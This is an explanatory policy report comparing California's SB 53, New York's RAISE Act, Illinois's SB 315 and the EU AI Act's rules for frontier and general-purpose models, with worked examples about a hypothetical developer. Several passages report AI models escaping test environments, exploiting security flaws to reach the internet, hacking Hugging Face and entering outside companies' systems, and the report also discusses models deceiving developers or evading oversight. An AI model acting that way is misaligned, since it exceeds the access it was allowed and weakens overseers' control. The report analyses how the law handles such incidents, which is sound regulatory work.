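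A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose Larkfield earned $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026. When it releases its model in March 2026, it needs to publish only a basic report. On 1 January 2027 it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a published safety framework, even though its model has not changed. The Act provides no grace period. Larkfield does not have to redo the March report, but its next release will need a fuller one. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Under the earlier threshold, Larkfield would already have been a large frontier developer when it released the model in March 2026.

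These definitions may change. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend updates. It must consider, among other factors, whether a company can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the Act will apply, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". Only the Legislature can adopt the updates, because the same late amendments removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation.

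### What falls due, and when

| When | Any frontier developer | A large frontier developer, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| At all times | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; make no misleading statement about doing so |
| Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report with basic facts | Add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played and other steps under the framework |
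| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Every year | Nothing | Review the framework and update it as appropriate |
| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Nothing | Publish the new text and a justification |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing more |
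| Within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | Nothing more |

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. An ordinary product page has most of this. Large developers also add summaries, which are more useful and can go in the system card, the document that leading companies already publish about a model's tests and abilities.

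Because the report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, a developer can publish it at the same time as the model. The public then gets no time to read the report before using the model, and the state gets no notice that a model is coming.

The Act lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and security for unreleased weights. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of the bill that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. Once a large developer has written its framework, however, it must comply with it.

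### What counts as deploying a model

The transparency report depends on deployment, which the Act defines as making "a frontier model available to a third party" that can then use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. The Act excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

Use by a company's own staff therefore never counts as a release. The exception for testers is helpful because developers might not lend models to evaluators if they had to publish the required disclosures first. The exception also covers contractors who help build the model.

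It is sometimes hard to tell whether a developer has deployed a model. Suppose Larkfield gives an unreleased model to ten corporate customers, who use it in their business and send back complaints. If the main purpose is to find faults, this is evaluation and no report is due, but if it is to win the customers over, Larkfield has deployed the model. Most early-access schemes serve both purposes, and Larkfield is the first to judge which is its main one. The Act also does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate", a company under common control, but uses the term in adding up revenue, so it is unclear whether a sister company is a third party.

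### Internal use and the quarterly summaries

The Act also covers models that stay in-house. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The quarterly summaries give the state some information about what the company found.

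The state's view of internal use is limited. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk, but the Act does not set a number of assessments or a starting date for the three-month period. A developer may choose a different schedule by notifying the office in writing. The schedule must be reasonable, but it does not need the office's agreement. If Larkfield were a large developer and its engineers began using the new model in January, the first summary might arrive in April, a month after release. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before the engineers started using the model.

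The public does not see these summaries. The office must restrict them to staff who need them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The anonymised report that the office must publish each year from 2027 covers incidents, not the summaries.

A company can narrow the duty further in its compliance document, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework applies to models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", and it covers internal models only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. The Act gives circumventing oversight as one example of an internal-use risk. An employee using a powerful model to cause harm would be another such risk, but OpenAI's stated scope for internal models does not cover it. The Act may allow this, since it requires a company to describe its approach but does not specify how thorough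 the approach must be. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The 15-day deadline is less strict than it looks, because most kinds of critical safety incident count only after harm has occurred. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened, and that includes more than $1 billion in property damage with nobody hurt. Only deception by a model against its own developer is reportable before any harm occurs, under the conditions described earlier. If a thief copied Larkfield's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, Larkfield would not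 yet have to report the theft.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under this definition, an escape that causes neither injury nor property damage above $1 billion is reportable in California only if the models deceived their developer to defeat its controls, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. Exploiting a security flaw may not count as deception. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI interpreted this requirement.

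In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had just had such an escape, so it was in a good position to know how little the law would have required of it.

### When an updated model needs a new report

Apart from incident reports, the Act follows a model after release only by requiring its developer to publish a new report on a "substantially modified version." The Act does not define that phrase and leaves each large developer to set the test in its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified versions, but they do not have to write a framework, so they do not have to write down a test.

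No state body has the task of defining "substantially modified". The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Unless the Legislature or a court defines the term, the companies' own definitions will stand.

JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, recommends that companies define "substantial modification" in their internal policies, and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. It doesn't specify how much of any of these would count as substantial. Developers routinely fine-tune released models, so a company that treated every such change as substantial would have to file a report on nearly every update.

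OpenAI's framework does not use the phrase. Its rules for updating a model's report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it may skip an update if, for instance, a stronger model is due within a month. It also "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

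Most of OpenAI's leading models are presumably sold in Europe as well, so the European rules may cover them in practice. But a model offered only in the United States would have no stated test for California's purposes. OpenAI's European test also looks at risk, and it can require an update when the company connects an unchanged model to new tools, whereas California's law refers to a modified version of the model. Giving the same weights access to a company's email system, or more computing time for each answer, may make them more dangerous without modifying them.

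Anthropic, which announced its SB 53 framework shortly before the law took effect, has proposed a federal law that would require companies to update system cards "if models are substantially modified". That wording would leave the same gap in federal law.

A workable test for when later training calls for a new report could use compute, abilities or risk. Compute is the easiest to measure. Larkfield could promise a new report whenever later training exceeds, say, 5% of the original run, or 10^25 operations. But a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model much more than a large amount of other training. Test scores track the danger more closely, but Larkfield would have to test every update before knowing whether it matters. Risk is what the public cares about, but it leaves a company the most discretion. Since a large developer must comply with its own framework, outsiders could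 at least hold it to whichever measure it chose.

### Two disputes over OpenAI's releases

In both public disputes so far, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of not following its own documents.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety framework. At that level the framework calls for safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model, where it wrote that a high cyber rating was not enough by itself to require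 the extra safeguards.

A company that interprets its own commitment on the day it releases a model is in effect deciding what it promised after it knows what keeping the promise would require. If that clarification changed the framework instead of explaining it, SB 53 would require the company to publish the revised text and a justification within 30 days.

The second dispute, in September, concerned OpenAI's framework of May 2026, which sets out numbered risk tiers and four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found that OpenAI assigned no tier in any category to its next three major releases, which were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published assessments under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project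 objected that the older document does not assess loss of control, the danger highlighted by the July escape. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it sets none for harmful manipulation, which it describes as exploratory, so the absence of a tier in that category proves little. The Midas Project's case is strongest on loss of control, for which the framework has three tiers and OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of the risks. SB 53 requires a large developer's report to summarise the assessments the developer made under its framework, with their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of its loss-of-control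 assessment if it made one, and if it did not make one, it seems to have departed from its framework.

An outside group could make this argument only because the law required both documents to be published. Outside checking can go little further than comparing published documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders cannot see the confidential internal-use summaries, so they cannot compare them with other documents.

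### New York: from a ban on risky releases to a 72-hour clock

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original wording was closer to SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it barred them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined deployment to include using a model as well as offering it to others, except for training and evaluation, so a developer would have had to write its safety protocol before using a model internally. The theft of a model's weights could be a reportable incident even without any injury, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

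Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described California as having given up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York then made much the same concessions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and amendments in March 2026 rewrote it largely on California's model. They removed the ban on risky releases and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold.

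New York's amended law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for these developers. Registration gives New York a list of developers to supervise. California's law does not create such a list.

After discovering a reportable incident, a developer has 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. Three days is little time to establish what happened, so first reports may lack detail. Developers may face the same problem under California's longer deadline, but that state's law lets them amend a report later. A company that operates in both states will have to investigate quickly enough to meet New York's deadline.

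*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the compulsory transparency they share is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That approach gives up the duty to avoid unreasonable risk in New York's first draft, which would have applied to whatever a developer built next, even if the legislature had not foreseen it. A developer can meet a duty to publish by accurately describing a bad decision.

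### Illinois: an outside check once a year

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Like the California and New York laws, it requires published frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which the other two laws do not require.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but late amendments removed the requirement. Illinois has now adopted one that starts in 2028. Because there are few leading developers, audits done for Illinois will cover companies that California and New York also regulate.

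An auditor with access to internal records could determine, for example, whether OpenAI assessed loss of control before it released Astra, which the Midas Project questioned but could not establish. The answer might come late, though, because a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next. OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026 alone.

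## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: duties over a model's whole life

The American state laws attach most of their duties to a model's release. The EU AI Act also attaches some duties to release, but its most demanding ones apply throughout a model's life.

The rules are in Articles 51 to 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Articles 51 and 52 identify the most capable models and set the procedure for reporting them to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 53 lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk.

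The European Commission enforces these articles through its AI Office. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run counts as work on the same model. A chatbot's first version and the version its users get two years later can therefore legally be the same model, and a duty that applied to the first still applies to the second without any new trigger.

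### Which models carry systemic risk

The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is too narrow to count.

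Article 51 singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the California threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

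The total includes nearly all the compute that adds to a model's abilities. Providers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly available. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers.

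### Telling the Commission before training

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its front), companies can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. In the Commission's view, a company has to make its estimate before the large pre-training run, so it must notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold.

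The notice is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method the company used to estimate it. The Commission learns that a large model is coming and roughly how large, but little about what the model will be able to do.

Larkfield, whose training run is 20 times the EU threshold, would have to give this notice if it planned to sell its model in Europe. Its managers approved the run in March 2025, before the rules applied. The Commission expected any company already planning such a run on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks, so Larkfield's notice would have been due by 16 August, about two weeks before training began.

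A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP sends no notice but keeps monitoring the model's compute for the rest of its life. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, sells it for a year, and then plans a round of reinforcement learning that will use another 4 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notice period starts when the company knows the model will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before the extra training begins.

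The company might object that the recital on cumulative compute refers to work done to improve a model "prior to deployment", and that its model is already deployed. The Commission's instruction to keep monitoring throughout the lifecycle weighs against this objection, as does the fact that nobody has deployed the improved version when the extra training takes place. The question remains open until a court rules on it.

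### When a company can be said to know

Article 52 doesn't define when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) set out six possible moments in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They are outside experts, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study without adopting its views.

| Knowledge point | When it falls | What the developer knows | Drawback as a trigger |
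|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | A rough design, and the most compute it could have | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The design, the approximate number of weights, the amount of data | Compute estimates still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A design and settings it has tested on smaller runs | The method may still change |
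| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of compute | Large sums already committed |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | The exact total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit resources. By then a developer has finished its scaling experiments and can estimate total compute with confidence, but has not yet used most of it. Notice at the planning stage would give officials up to a year's warning, but the project might still change completely. Notice at the end would be accurate but too late to help prevent harm.

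Their study gives inconsistent estimates of how long before training this moment comes. The list of six points puts it between a few days and two weeks before, but the summary estimates one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. The difference matters because Article 52 then gives a company two more weeks to notify the Commission. A company that commits its chips three days before training and uses the full two weeks would notify the Commission 11 days into the run.

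The Commission did not adopt any of the six points by name. It wants the estimate before the run starts, and notice once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to cross the threshold. That standard could apply well before resource commitment, since Larkfield's managers knew in March roughly what they would use in September. But a developer that delays its formal estimate until August can make a late notice look timely, and the Commission would have to request internal documents to show what the company knew and when.

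Erben and colleagues also proposed a more detailed submission when training ends and another when the model is final, because officials can learn little about risk from a notice sent before training. The Commission's guidelines include neither submission.

All six points assume that training has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that this may stop being true, because a developer could keep updating a pre-trained model indefinitely, adding a little compute at a time. Large-scale post-training of an existing model can also skip the design stage and some of the experiments that would otherwise give early warning.

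Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it on fresh data every month, using another 2 × 10^23 FLOP each time. The model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold after ten months. If the company approves the training one month at a time, it can say that it didn't know the model would reach the threshold until the tenth month. Erben and colleagues would instead require notice when a provider commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They don't say how long the period should be. This company would notify at the outset if the period were 12 months, or four months in if it were six. The Commission's monitoring duty eventually catches such a model, but with much less warning.

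### Contesting the classification, and notifying again

A provider whose model meets the threshold may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider can support this with benchmark scores or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. Erben and colleagues expected this argument to be difficult to make when the provider commits resources, though it could compare its planned design with existing models.

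In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its provider's safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the provider must keep managing that risk. The provider can use those safeguards to meet its duties under Article 55, but they don't exempt it from those duties.

The Commission judges whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. As the leading models improve, the provider of a model slightly above 10^25 floating-point operations should therefore have a better case that its model lacks such capabilities.

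Filing these arguments doesn't suspend any duty. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has been subject to the systemic-risk rules since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, those duties end when it notifies the provider.

Even after the Commission accepts a provider's case, the provider must notify it again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, if it learns that one will, or if it learns that the information was seriously incomplete or misleading. This is a change trigger, and which changes count depends on the evidence the provider relied on. Suppose a company persuades the Commission by showing that its model solves 30% of a set of hard programming tasks when the leading models solve 80%. If it then plans reinforcement learning that it expects to raise the score to 70%, it must notify the Commission, which can reverse its decision.

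### What falls due at release, and what keeps running

Most of the duties in Article 53 begin with a document that the provider must have ready when it places the model on the market. Article 55 sets no such starting date, and the Commission interprets that article's duties as applying throughout the model's lifecycle.

| Duty | When the model goes on the market | Over the rest of its life |
|---|---|---|
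| Documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model | Draw it up | Keep it up to date |
| Copyright policy | Have one in place | Apply it throughout |
| Public summary of training content | Publish it | Update it when the AI Office's template requires |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Already under way | Continue |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Already in place | Continue |
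| Serious incidents | Have a way to track them | Report without undue delay |

The last three rows apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A provider can do this through an online interface, a download or a chatbot. Only the first supply counts, so each model has a single date of placing on the market.

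The Commission also considers a model placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. If Larkfield used its unreleased model to sort job applications from people in France, that would count. Its engineers' use of the model in January to write the company's software is harder to classify, because it depends on whether Larkfield could deliver its products without that help. Using the model only for research on its successor probably wouldn't count.

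This goes further than California, where use by a company's own staff never counts as a release. It is also a broad reading of the Act, whose definition refers to "supply" for distribution or use. A company that used its model only internally might dispute that it had supplied anything.

The public summary is the easiest of these duties for outsiders to check, and compliance was slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules began to apply, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data, far less detailed than the AI Office's template requires. Summaries that follow the template appeared later. Maynard, who collects them on a personal website, compared 11, including those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The template's top size band starts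 at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so Gemini 3 Pro falls in the same band as an open model with three billion weights.

### How the Code of Practice puts dates on "continuously"

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for meeting the duty to assess risk "continuously".

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. If a company signs, the Commission concentrates on whether it is following the Code, though signing does not prove compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information, including about changes it has made to its models.

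| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Confirm a safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market |
| Give the AI Office the framework, or an update to it | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months from placing on the market, or sooner if there are grounds to think it inadequate |
| Run lighter tests | At trigger points that the company sets and justifies |
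| Carry out a full risk assessment | Before placing on the market, and whenever the model report needs updating |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By the time of placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the report for a deliberate change | Before the changed version goes on the market |
| Update the report for other reasons | Within a reasonable time |
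| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months |

The first deadline runs from the notification, so a developer may confirm its framework after training has started. Larkfield notifies the Commission on 16 August, begins training on 1 September and has until 13 September to confirm its framework. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began.

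The framework has to state which risk levels the company has defined, what safeguards each level requires and when the company expects to reach the next one. It must also set the trigger points for lighter tests, which can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full testing standards. The company can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, number or type of users, the compute the model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. Larkfield might test after every 5 × 10^25 operations, every three months after release, and before it connects the model to the internet.

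The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, so a company could space them widely and still have a framework that describes and justifies them. But the AI Office receives the unredacted text and can question the choice, whereas California's law gives no agency the job of judging whether a framework is good enough.

If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the company widens its testing or moves to the full assessment. In the full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable. This is close to the rule against unreasonable risk that New York dropped, although the company makes the judgment itself.

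In the model report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If one of the named conditions occurs, the company must update the report. The company therefore sets some of the conditions for an update in advance, before it has a commercial reason to interpret them narrowly.

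For the European market, OpenAI's framework adopts most of the Code's other grounds for an update. The Code also lists near misses and the use of more compute for each answer.

OpenAI's exception to the six-monthly update, for when a stronger model is due within a month, also comes from the Code. The Code also lets a company skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model the company has already assessed.

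Incident reports have separate deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that. A breach includes the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. If someone stole Larkfield's weights, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days, but California would not yet require it to tell anyone.

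### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and a second line of inquiry into copyright and transparency, aimed particularly at companies that had not published training summaries.

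The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests, including the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes another case, disclosed by Google in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

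Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code's deadlines, the AI Office should receive a report of a serious breach within five days, so his complaint suggests that the company either reported late or did not think it had to file a report.

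According to a Euronews report relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

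Any such case will test how early the Act's duties begin. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Lawyers have told reporters that this exemption puts testing outside the Act, Constantin writes. On a strict reading, a model that escapes before its developer has supplied it to anyone is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

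The Commission can answer that Article 52 requires notice before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models. It can also argue, on the whole-life reading, that if the escaped system was a new version of a model already on the market, it was part of that model and the exemption no longer covered it.

That argument doesn't help with a model that a company has pre-trained from scratch and never released. For such a model, the Commission would have to rely on the recitals, which refer to the "entire model's lifecycle", against the wording of the definition. The lawyers' reading seems closer to the text, but the Commission's seems closer to the purpose of the rules, since continuous risk assessment should prevent a model from escaping during testing.

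The available remedies also depend on the model's stage. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would have little effect on a model that has never been released, so the Commission would have to rely on fines or order better containment.

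### Does one long life solve the problem of updates?

If every later version counts as the same model, nobody has to decide whether a change is big enough to create a new one. This works for the continuous duties. Larkfield must keep assessing risks, securing the model and reporting incidents after any update, and it cannot avoid these duties by renaming the model.

The Code sets dates for some steps, but other updates depend on how significant a change is. A company updates its report when its reasons for accepting the risks have been "materially undermined", and the company decides whether that has happened. Small daily changes, as in Kwon and Casper's example, may never seem material. The six-monthly update reduces this problem for a company's most capable models. A less capable model that gains new training or tools after release has no fixed date for another report, unless the company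 chose one as a trigger point.

Companies that haven't signed the Code have even less guidance. The Commission's guidelines suggest thorough measures "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but they don't define the intervals or the decisions.

The whole-life reading also has to distinguish one model from the next, and it counts a model as new only after a new large pre-training run. A developer can now make an old model much stronger with more reinforcement learning, but legally it is still the old model, which has already been placed on the market, something that happens only once per model. A company that trained continuously could keep a single model, in law, for a decade.

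Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's output, is hard to fit into this scheme. The Commission mentions it among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, which suggests that the new model may count as part of the older model's life. But when providers add up training compute, they may leave out the compute used to train the older model, so a company could argue that it has a separate model well under 10^25 floating-point operations.

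For older models, this reading works to the provider's advantage. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission writes that this covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle. If Larkfield had released an earlier model in July 2025 and retrained it in 2026 with as much compute as the first time, the retrained version would count as the same model and would seem to keep the 2027 deadline. A rival that pre-trained an equally capable model from scratch and released it in 2026, on the same day as Larkfield's retrained model, would have to comply at once.

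The Commission could still object that a provider must take "the necessary steps" towards compliance in the meantime, and the gap will close in August 2027 anyway. Until then, the original developer is better placed than a customer who makes the same changes to an older model. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that if another company significantly changes an older model on or after 2 August 2025, the rules should apply to that company, but only for the modified version.

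## When another company modifies the model: the EU's one-third test

When a developer retrains its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, but a different rule applies when an unrelated company does the retraining. According to one of the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn one model into another. However, the Act sets no test for when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider, with a provider's duties.

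Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier (a company that alters someone else's model) becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change significantly affects how general the model is, what it can do or the systemic risk it poses. Few companies could judge that with confidence, so the Commission added an indicative criterion that a modifier counts as a provider if its changes used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

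Larkfield's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the threshold for its customers is a third of that, about 6.7 × 10^25. The drug company used 4 × 10^25 and the legal-software company 2 × 10^25, so neither becomes a provider. SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25, so it would have covered the drug company.

The rule applies only to a company that is independent of the original provider and not working on its behalf. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, particularly when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service without holding a copy. Such a customer may not count as the modifier.

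### When the original compute is secret

A customer may not know how much compute training the original model took, since developers often don't publish the figure. If the customer cannot estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

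Both figures are based on the smallest models in their class, so a modifier who can't estimate the original model's training compute faces a lower threshold. If Larkfield kept its total secret and its two customers could not estimate it, both would exceed the fallback threshold several times over and become providers, although neither used more than a fifth of the original compute. They would have good reason to ask Larkfield for the number. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

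### Why the line is relative

The Commission's reasoning uses the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D for a standard language model, where C is training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A modifier starts with the original developer's weights, so P cancels out when its compute is divided by the original developer's, leaving the ratio of tokens. In effect, the modifier meets the test if it trained the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

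Under a fixed compute threshold, training on the same amount of new data could make a company the provider of a large model but not of a small one. The Commission wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. It argues that the one-third test's lower threshold for small models doesn't discourage companies from modifying them, because doing so takes less compute.

The reasoning fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model produces its own practice answers and much of the compute can go into generating text rather than learning from it. A relative threshold also rises with the original model's training compute. A company could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Larkfield's model without becoming a provider, although the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch with a sixth of that amount.

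### What a modifier owes

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has lighter duties than the original developer. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary only have to cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

This relief does not extend to models with systemic risk. If the original model was in that class, the Commission presumes the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

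### Composer 2: three times the original

In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet its criterion, which it called primarily forward-looking. Eight months later, the coding-software company Cursor released a model that appears to meet it by a wide margin.

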